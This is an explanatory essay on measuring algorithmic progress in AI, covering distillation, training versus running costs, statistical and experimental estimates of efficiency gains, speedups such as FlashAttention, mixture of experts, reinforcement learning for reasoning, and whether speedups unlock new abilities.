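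For reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Forethought suspects that the gain grows with compute, because a model that hardly ever succeeds learns little from being rewarded for success. It also notes that much of the value probably lies in how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

### Distillation

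Distillation is a way of training one model, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct answer for each token. From "she drank a cup of tea", a model learns that "tea" came next. A teacher gives a probability for every token it knows, perhaps 0.5 for "tea", 0.4 for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The student then also learns that coffee would have been a sensible guess. In the simplest version, its loss on each token is

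loss = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute if one counts only the student model. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a student that kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT, its teacher, while using about 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, but adding the teacher's training compute brings the total to about 103 per cent of BERT's, for a slightly worse model.

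Multiplying this gain by a developer's compute budget gives a badly wrong answer. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10^25 FLOP, a 30-fold gain would seem to give the next 10^25 FLOP run an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But Ho points out that the developer has no teacher of that quality to learn from. Distillation lets developers reproduce the existing model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't improve the best model anyone can build.

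Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation works better than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a good teacher already existed, distillation gave a better student on a modest compute budget. With enough compute or data, ordinary training always caught up, though larger students needed more. If the developer also had to train the teacher and used it for only one student, spending the whole compute budget on training the student directly was always better.

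In their results, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. A student can also outperform its teacher. This doesn't necessarily push the frontier forward, because ordinary training could make the same student at least as good, given enough data and compute.

These experiments measured how well models predict text. Byrnes mentions distillation with a different aim, which is to train a model to give quickly the answers that a model reached by thinking for longer. If the student then also thought for longer, it might solve problems that its teacher could not. Busbridge and colleagues didn't test that case, so their results don't rule it out. But for ordinary distillation from a large model to a small one, the evidence supports treating the gain as a reduction in the compute needed to reproduce abilities that the large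 model already has.

### Training costs and running costs

A compute-equivalent gain normally refers to training. A developer also pays each time someone uses the model, and a change that lowers either the training cost or the running cost can raise the other.

Asking a model to reason step by step requires no extra training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it was worth more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, but that it also made each answer about 10 times as expensive. Suppose the gain is exactly 9. The developer could instead train a larger model with 9 times the compute, splitting the increase evenly so that it has 3 times as many parameters and 3 times as much data. Each token would then cost about 3 times as much to produce. If T is the original training compute and R is the compute that users would consume without step-by-step reasoning, the totals are

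original model with step-by-step reasoning: T + 10R

larger model without it: 9T + 3R

Step-by-step reasoning takes less compute than training the larger model as long as R is less than about 1.14 times T. Above that ratio, the developer would do better to train the larger model. The gain is 9 in both cases, so it doesn't show which option is better.

Developers also often make the opposite trade, training a small model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This wastes training compute, but a company with enough users can still save money overall. Some inventions lower only the running cost. Patel and Han note that grouped-query attention, which reduces how much a model has to keep in memory while it generates text, doesn't show up in their compute multipliers.

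Distillation matters most here, and Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. If a company that uses AI systems as researchers combines savings in running costs and training into one total for "effective compute", that total hides the choice between running more researchers and training better ones.

### When one number is enough

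A single multiplier works well for small changes in scale. In the example with exponents of 0.15 and 0.18, the gain changes by only 12 per cent when compute doubles. A developer choosing between a faster kernel and a new update rule for the next training run can treat both as extra compute, provided someone has measured the update rule near the size of that run. Over a tenfold increase the gain changes by 47 per cent, which is still tolerable for a rough plan. Over a thousandfold increase, a forecast that used a single multiplier would be wrong by a factor of 3.2.

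The number is also reliable when the gain is constant. On current evidence, the gains from many transformer refinements are close to constant. For these refinements, it is right to count everything as compute, because a discovery about learning and a faster kernel give the same reduction in loss. The fact that only one of them involved an insight into how models learn makes no difference to the finished model.

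Effective compute is misleading when people use it to predict where self-improvement leads. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the effective compute. An AI researcher that finds only twofold gains, whether in kernels or in learning rules, would need almost seven of them for each halving. If it raised the exponent to 0.18, each later halving would take about 47 times the compute. No number of twofold gains could substitute for a method that teaches models something the old method could never learn.

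## What has driven past progress: more hardware, more efficient methods or new abilities?

The compute used to train a leading language model has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Over the same years, researchers found better architectures and training text, and trained models to reason at length before answering. How much each contributed matters for self-improvement, because AI systems doing research could find better methods far more quickly than anyone could build chip factories.

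### Where the extra compute came from

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates last updated in November 2026, the cost of a leading training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so the growth came mostly from higher spending and partly from better chips.

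An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI covers leading models since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips for a training run as the year before, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and the run lasted 1.53 times as long. Utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but that figure is based on only 22 models.

Runs can't keep getting longer at that pace. If a run lasts too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

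In this accounting, throughput gains count as hardware, because a faster kernel shows up only as more operations. The 1.1-fold rise in utilization probably understates the work behind it, since engineers must keep improving the code just to hold utilization steady as clusters grow.

### Trend lines at fixed performance

Researchers can't measure software progress, also called algorithmic progress, as directly as they can count chips. One way to estimate it is to pick a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute each year, and draw a line through the results.

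Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency gains in training image classifiers. They trained open-source versions of well-known networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the same period, Moore's law, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain.

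Small training choices affected the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. For many of the newer networks, lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

The choice of performance level can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold gain each year. For 88 per cent, it halved every 0.67 months. At that rate, the yearly gain would be nearly 250,000-fold, which is absurd. Few models had reached 88 per cent, and a line fitted to so few points can have almost any slope.

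The language model GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through these two models implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12 a year, or about 244 million. The difference in compute simply reflects the two companies' different methods and budgets that summer.

### Statistical models

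The other approach uses many models at once, including ones with very different performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores on standard texts. They adapted the Chinchilla law so that parameters and data become more valuable each year:

L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

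Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates in the value of a parameter and of a training token. A model from a later year therefore behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. The formula leaves out the floor, E, because the data couldn't determine it. A computer finds the constants that best match the 231 results.

In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they estimate that effective compute grew 22 billion-fold.

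Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, though people often quote it as a measurement. They say they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also doubt that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as an old one with thousands of times the compute, because some methods may work well only at large scale.

They then estimated how much of the improvement in performance came from each source. Because the effects interact, each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made, so they averaged it over all possible orders. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The share due to algorithms was 41 per cent between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7 per cent between an early transformer and GPT-3. They saw no sign that algorithmic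 progress had slowed after the transformer, and thought it more likely that spending on compute had grown faster.

The later estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so there are few long series of comparable models. Results can differ by method even within a single paper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a main statistical estimate of about sixfold a year, while its direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold.

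### Whitfill's objection

Statistical models of this kind usually assume that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the results, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

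A statistical estimate of progress can credit better algorithms with gains that came from more data. If a company's methods are good enough, it can release the best model after training on a modest amount of text, and it has little reason to use more. A rival with worse methods needs far more text to do about as well. A statistician who sees only the losses and the dataset sizes would conclude that extra data hardly helps. Because models did keep improving, the statistician would then attribute the improvement to the only other explanation in the equation, the passage of time, which stands for better algorithms.

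The bias can also make estimates of software progress too low. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 93 per cent when better algorithms were paired with smaller datasets, and at 16.5 per cent when they were paired with larger ones.

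Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the real estimates are too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which describes how strongly loss falls as data grows, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. Their equation divides by β to get the rate of progress, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over the whole period. That is hard to believe, since later experiments found a larger gain even between very small models. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

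But the assumption of equal algorithms looks wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) allows efficiency to vary between companies and between individual models. In one version of the calculation, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 186 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom, after adjusting for date and company. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry was between 7.5-fold and 11-fold, while the training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold. On these figures, scale mattered far more at the frontier than shared algorithmic progress.

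### Taking a transformer apart

Whitfill recommends experiments, in which the researcher decides who gets which algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version, adjusted the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

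Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each main operation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference.

These gains overlap. Based on the results of reverting each part separately, reverting four of the newer parts together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by only 1.33. Combining the transformer's measured 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM with published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of cutting text into tokens gave a total gain of only about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

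Scale accounted for most of the difference. Based on curves fitted to models of different sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

Chinchilla scaling also became more valuable as compute budgets grew. Under the earlier scaling law, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with 100 times the compute would use 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, both grow roughly equally, so following Kaplan's law wastes a larger share of the compute as the imbalance grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from the two laws, without training any models, and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

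All the other improvements came to about 2.6-fold, after an adjustment for overlap. Multiplying the three parts gives the total:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, one compares their shares using logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and the switch to transformers alone for 72 per cent. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small, untested inventions could explain the difference.

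This affects how to read the earlier estimates, because the transformer's growing lead looks like a steady stream of inventions in a statistical model that links efficiency to the calendar. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP might have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency from all the algorithmic progress of the period.

The estimate's weakness is that it extrapolates from LSTMs trained with at most about 10^17 FLOP to 2023 budgets more than 100,000 times larger. A harsher test gave totals between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold, compared with 485-fold to 35,860-fold in the other test, but it also altered the curves in the range where the researchers had measurements. Epoch AI and Forethought quote gains above 20,000-fold from an earlier version of the paper, which calculated them for larger budgets.

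Better hyperparameters for the LSTM might also close some of the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Other evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. A study of speech models also found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs, while studies of other architectures found little difference. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider it settled that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and that the usual practice of treating it as a separate multiplier is therefore wrong. The direction of the effect seems well supported, at least for the transformer, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

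### The case for better data

Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses that software progress, counting both pre-training and later training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the similarity of the two models' designs. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts and different forms of attention, but nobody thinks these changes account for a million-fold gain.

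Millidge argues that better data could explain much of the rest. Companies' spending on data supports this. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. The calculations by Ho and colleagues can't rule out this explanation, because a model may learn more from each token thanks to a better algorithm or better text, and their equation treats the two alike.

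Better data is also a more plausible explanation for the most recent progress than algorithms that pay off only at larger scale. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which such algorithms can't explain. But he isn't sure that data accounts for enough of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

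Some of the gain may also reflect a change in what models are good at. Millidge suspects that Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, would beat the much newer Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008. No benchmark tests this, and there is little demand for one.

Patel and Han ran the most direct test so far. Their separate gains from newer text and newer recipes would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together gave a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

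| Source | Basis of the estimate | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with recipes and text from 2019 and 2025 | 1.57 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6 |
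| Epoch AI | Guess that includes later training | 10 |

For language models, the experiments give lower figures than the statistical models, partly because experimenters can't test methods that companies keep secret and usually test published ones on small models. The highest figures also include gains from some later training and rely on benchmarks that developers try hard to do well on. Progress may have sped up, but the table can't show that because each row measures something different.

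### Training GPT-2 for $73

All these estimates count operations, but progress can also be measured in dollars. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 chips for a week. Nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight newer chips, for $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

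Byrnes used this as a check on his view that learning algorithms have improved fairly slowly since the transformer. He suggests the following split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Faster execution on the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes based only the hardware figure on a published trend. He chose the others to be plausible and didn't measure them. So the agreement shows only that his view is consistent with the total. A split with a larger factor for algorithms and a smaller one for data would fit just as well. Nanochat's code is public, so someone could test the split by training it on GPT-2's kind of data or by restoring the old architecture.

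His table does have a row for throughput gains, which the operation counts omit. Those gains can be large. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier than AlexNet, fell 10-fold in four years. In a public contest to train a network to the same accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips, better algorithms and better use of the hardware all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to faster code. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress, but their method can't detect it because FlashAttention doesn't change the number of parameters or tokens.

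### New abilities and later training

Later training, with human feedback or rewards for correct answers, is the biggest gap in the evidence. Ho and colleagues exclude it, as do Gundlach and colleagues. Some newer statistical estimates include part of it, but companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that no one can work out a reliable trend. Anthropic has given a figure of threefold a year, which it calls informal and doesn't explain.

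The results of this new kind of training are easier to see than its efficiency. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

Reasoning models don't necessarily have abilities that the old methods could never reach. Developers also spent heavily on the new training and may have aimed it at the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much further a model without reasoning would get with the same total compute, including the extra compute that a reasoning model uses each time it answers. That comparison would also test whether Hernandez and Brown's view that new abilities matter more than measurable savings holds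 for language models.

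## Can a speedup give models new abilities?

Some famous advances in AI came just after somebody reduced the time or memory a computation needed, even though a throughput gain leaves a model's outputs unchanged and so shouldn't give the model new abilities. To find out what the speedup contributed, one can ask whether the slower program would have produced the same model, given enough time and memory.

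### AlexNet on two graphics cards

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across a picture and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every unit. The idea was decades old, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that large networks of this kind had required too much computation to train on high-resolution pictures.

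They wrote fast convolution code for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once. A filter's result at one place in a picture doesn't depend on its result anywhere else, so a GPU can compute the results for every place together. The network had 60 million parameters, too many for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they spread it over two. Training took five to six days. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

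The fast code was a throughput gain, because a slower chip would eventually have produced the same network. But the researchers also changed how the network learned. Most earlier networks passed each unit's output through an S-shaped curve, whose flat ends make the gradients tiny. AlexNet used max(0, x) instead. A small test network with this function reached the same training error six times as fast, and the researchers write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without it. So a compute-efficiency gain and a throughput gain both helped make AlexNet practical to train.

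The network was then large enough to memorise its training pictures. The researchers countered this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly. They also added shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and say that without these they would have had to use a much smaller network. Fast code alone would probably have given them a large network that did poorly on new pictures.

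### Reading a whole text at once

An LSTM's internal state after each token depends on its state after the previous one, so the computer can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999. This wastes much of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this dependency with the transformer. Its attention operation turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The computer scores each query against every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. All the comparisons can run at the same time. During training the whole text is known, so the model can predict all the tokens at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. When the model generates new text, it still has to produce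 one token at a time.

An attention layer needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM's, for short texts but more for long ones. For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes roughly n² × d operations and recurrence takes roughly n × d². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document.

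The transformer also learns differently from an LSTM. In an LSTM, information from the first token has to persist through 999 updates to affect the thousandth, while attention connects the two tokens directly. The transformer therefore fails the output test for a throughput gain, even though much of its appeal was speed.

The original transformer results make it hard to separate the benefits of parallelism and better learning. The smaller of two transformers trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system, a combination of several models, with a reported 23 times less compute. But the reported 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP works out at about 9.5 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly the chip's rated maximum. The figure seems to measure chip time, so the saving would reflect busier chips as well as better learning. Gundlach and colleagues counted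 operations instead, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM still grew with scale, so parallelism can't be the whole explanation.

### FlashAttention and longer inputs

Comparing every token with every other produces a table of scores. For 16,384 tokens, the table has 268 million entries and takes more than 500 megabytes at two bytes per entry, and a model needs many such tables. Ordinary attention code writes each table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to convert the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back.

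FlashAttention avoids storing the table. It loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into memory on the chip itself, which is about ten times as fast but tiny, and adds each block's contribution to a running result. The difficulty is that the weights in a row must add up to 1, which seems to require the whole row. The program solves this by keeping two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m) over the scores so far. When a new block arrives, it updates the sum:

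ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + e^(m_block − m_new) × ℓ_block

The program rescales the partial result in the same way. After the last block, the answer matches ordinary attention's, apart from rounding. To calculate the gradients, the program recomputes pieces of the table, which is faster than fetching them from main memory.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested its method on the attention in a medium-sized GPT-2. The method increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

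They then trained the small version of GPT-2 on longer inputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Code | Input length (tokens) | Perplexity | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, an earlier fast program | 1,000 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| FlashAttention | 1,000 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| FlashAttention | 2,000 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| FlashAttention | 4,000 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

When the input length stayed the same, the faster code saved two days but did not improve the model. The model improved when the researchers used some of the saved time for longer inputs.

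Dao and colleagues' most striking result came from Path-X, a test in which a model receives a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and has to decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, which gets 50 per cent right. A transformer with FlashAttention got 61.4 per cent right, which they count among "entirely new capabilities". They had first trained it on smaller pictures, so the result wasn't due to the speedup alone.

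The memory FlashAttention needs grows only in proportion to input length, which helps explain how the model could handle inputs of 16,384 tokens. Speed alone doesn't explain it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention's arithmetic and memory traffic still grow with the square of the input length, so making attention three times as fast allows inputs only about 1.7 times as long in the same time. FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain stays at about 1, so that measure doesn't reflect the model's ability to handle longer inputs.

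Reducing the arithmetic was not enough either. Approximate forms of attention, such as Linformer and Performer, need less of it on long inputs, but no model using them had scored better than chance on Path-X.

Researchers have also made long inputs practical by changing the model. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that greatly reduced memory use but made models somewhat worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost quality. Like FlashAttention, these methods ease memory limits, but unlike FlashAttention, they change the model's answers.

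### Speedups that unlocked nothing visible

Most speedups don't produce a new ability like the one on Path-X. Dao and colleagues also used FlashAttention to train BERT, an older language model, to the same accuracy in 17.4 minutes instead of 20.0. On a set of five tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, FlashAttention made training 2.4 times as fast, while average accuracy went from 59.3 to 59.8 per cent. Dao and colleagues warn that scores on these tasks depend heavily on tuning.

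Longer inputs sometimes lowered performance. On hospital records, one model's score fell from 52.8 to 50.7 when inputs went from 512 to 1,024 tokens, but it reached 57.1 at 16,384 tokens.

Nanochat matched GPT-2 at a much lower cost, but it brought no new ability either, and faster code accounted for only part of the saving. Byrnes mentions a pure speedup from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly, where updating a standard software package saved 9 per cent of the time. In all these cases, developers could already afford the result. A speedup makes a visible difference when cost or memory is the obstacle and the existing learning method would work once it was removed.

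### Mixture of experts

A transformer layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and contains many of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with several such networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 64 experts with a billion parameters each and uses two per token. The experts hold 64 billion parameters in total, but running the chosen two on a token takes only about as much arithmetic as running a 2-billion-parameter network.

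The saving is in arithmetic, not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. It is a compute-efficiency gain, since the model computes a different function from one that uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a twofold gain, which Byrnes raises to perhaps threefold for the refined version in DeepSeek-V3.

Mixture of experts alone does not seem to have produced any new ability. An early mixture-of-experts model, listed in Vaswani and colleagues' results table, translated somewhat better than a Google system that took about as much compute to train. The technique's main effect has been to make very large models practical, and the next advance depended on strong models.

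### When rewards start to work

To train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, developers have it attempt each problem several times and use a program to check the final answers. They then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each problem with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

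Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

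If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 16 attempts, this is 81 per cent for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and 1.6 per cent for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. The weaker model would have a 63 per cent chance with 1,000 attempts, but these would take over 60 times as much computation.

Attempts take a lot of compute because they are long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts them at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for some problems and describes how most of the chips can sit idle while the longest answer finishes. Faster inference therefore allows more attempts, which makes some previously hopeless problems useful for training. A better base model has the same effect by raising p.

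How much reinforcement learning helps depends heavily on the base model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek found. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it did not meaningfully improve two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The company then moved to larger models, including a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, which scored 71 per cent on AIME.

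A large model isn't strictly necessary, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists models with 7 billion parameters that scored between 59 and 70 per cent. Their developers started from a small model that had already learned from the large model's answers. The training method also mattered. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning reached 47 per cent and another team's reached 60.

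Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a model that usually fails on one attempt may still be able to solve the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often improves accuracy on the first attempt without increasing the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) repeatedly resampled a base model's answers without further training, favouring text to which the model assigned a high probability. This method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

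On tests like these, much of the benefit seems to be that models need fewer attempts. But the curriculum paper argues that adding structure to the training can bring previously unsolved problems within reach. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes recent work in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities once earlier training had supplied the basic skills. The disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. If a base model would succeed only once in a billion attempts, nobody can run enough of them to find the success, so for practical purposes the ability is new.

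### How much compute is later training worth?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from the first reasoning models. It fits a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, dividing that compute by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, gives about 9. Across the pairs of models and three benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

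That figure includes gains from longer thinking, which uses more computation each time the model runs. For one pair of Claude models, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and longer thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. Pairing the models also involves guesswork. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no gain. The benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, which suits this kind of training.

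Other methods used after pre-training give gains of a similar size. According to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson and colleagues found that each method usually gives a gain of 5 to 30 times. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion on mathematics problems by generating 100 solutions to each problem and having a second model pick the best. This was a gain of more than 26 times, although each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

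Generating more candidate answers can also help. A small version of the programming system AlphaCode that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a version that took about 100 times as much compute to train but generated only 1,000. Faster inference makes such methods more practical.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, which may favour benchmarks where a method does well. Sometimes the comparison models also differed in other ways. A high figure can mean only that more pre-training hardly helps on that benchmark. One such calculation gave 1.2 million, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They also suspect that gains on the same task overlap, and they consider the measure meaningless for tasks that a plain language model can't do at all, such as browsing the web.

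### The threshold argument

Suppose an ability appears only above 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and a developer has the budget for 6 × 10^25. Doubling the speed of its code would raise that to 1.2 × 10^26, so its next model would have the ability. By this argument, a modest speedup found by an AI agent, such as the one Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found for FlashAttention, could produce a more capable successor.

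Some evidence supports thresholds like this. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

The usual reply is that the speedup only made the ability arrive sooner. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a twofold speedup brings an ability forward by about five months, and a tenfold speedup by about 17 months. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve AlexNet "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The ability itself came from a learning method that worked with that much compute, and the same speedup would have been useless with a method that didn't.

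This is right about where the ability comes from, but it applies equally to any discovery about learning that gives the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, as an improvement that works across model sizes. Other discoveries do more, because their advantage grows with scale or they remove a limit that extra compute can't overcome.

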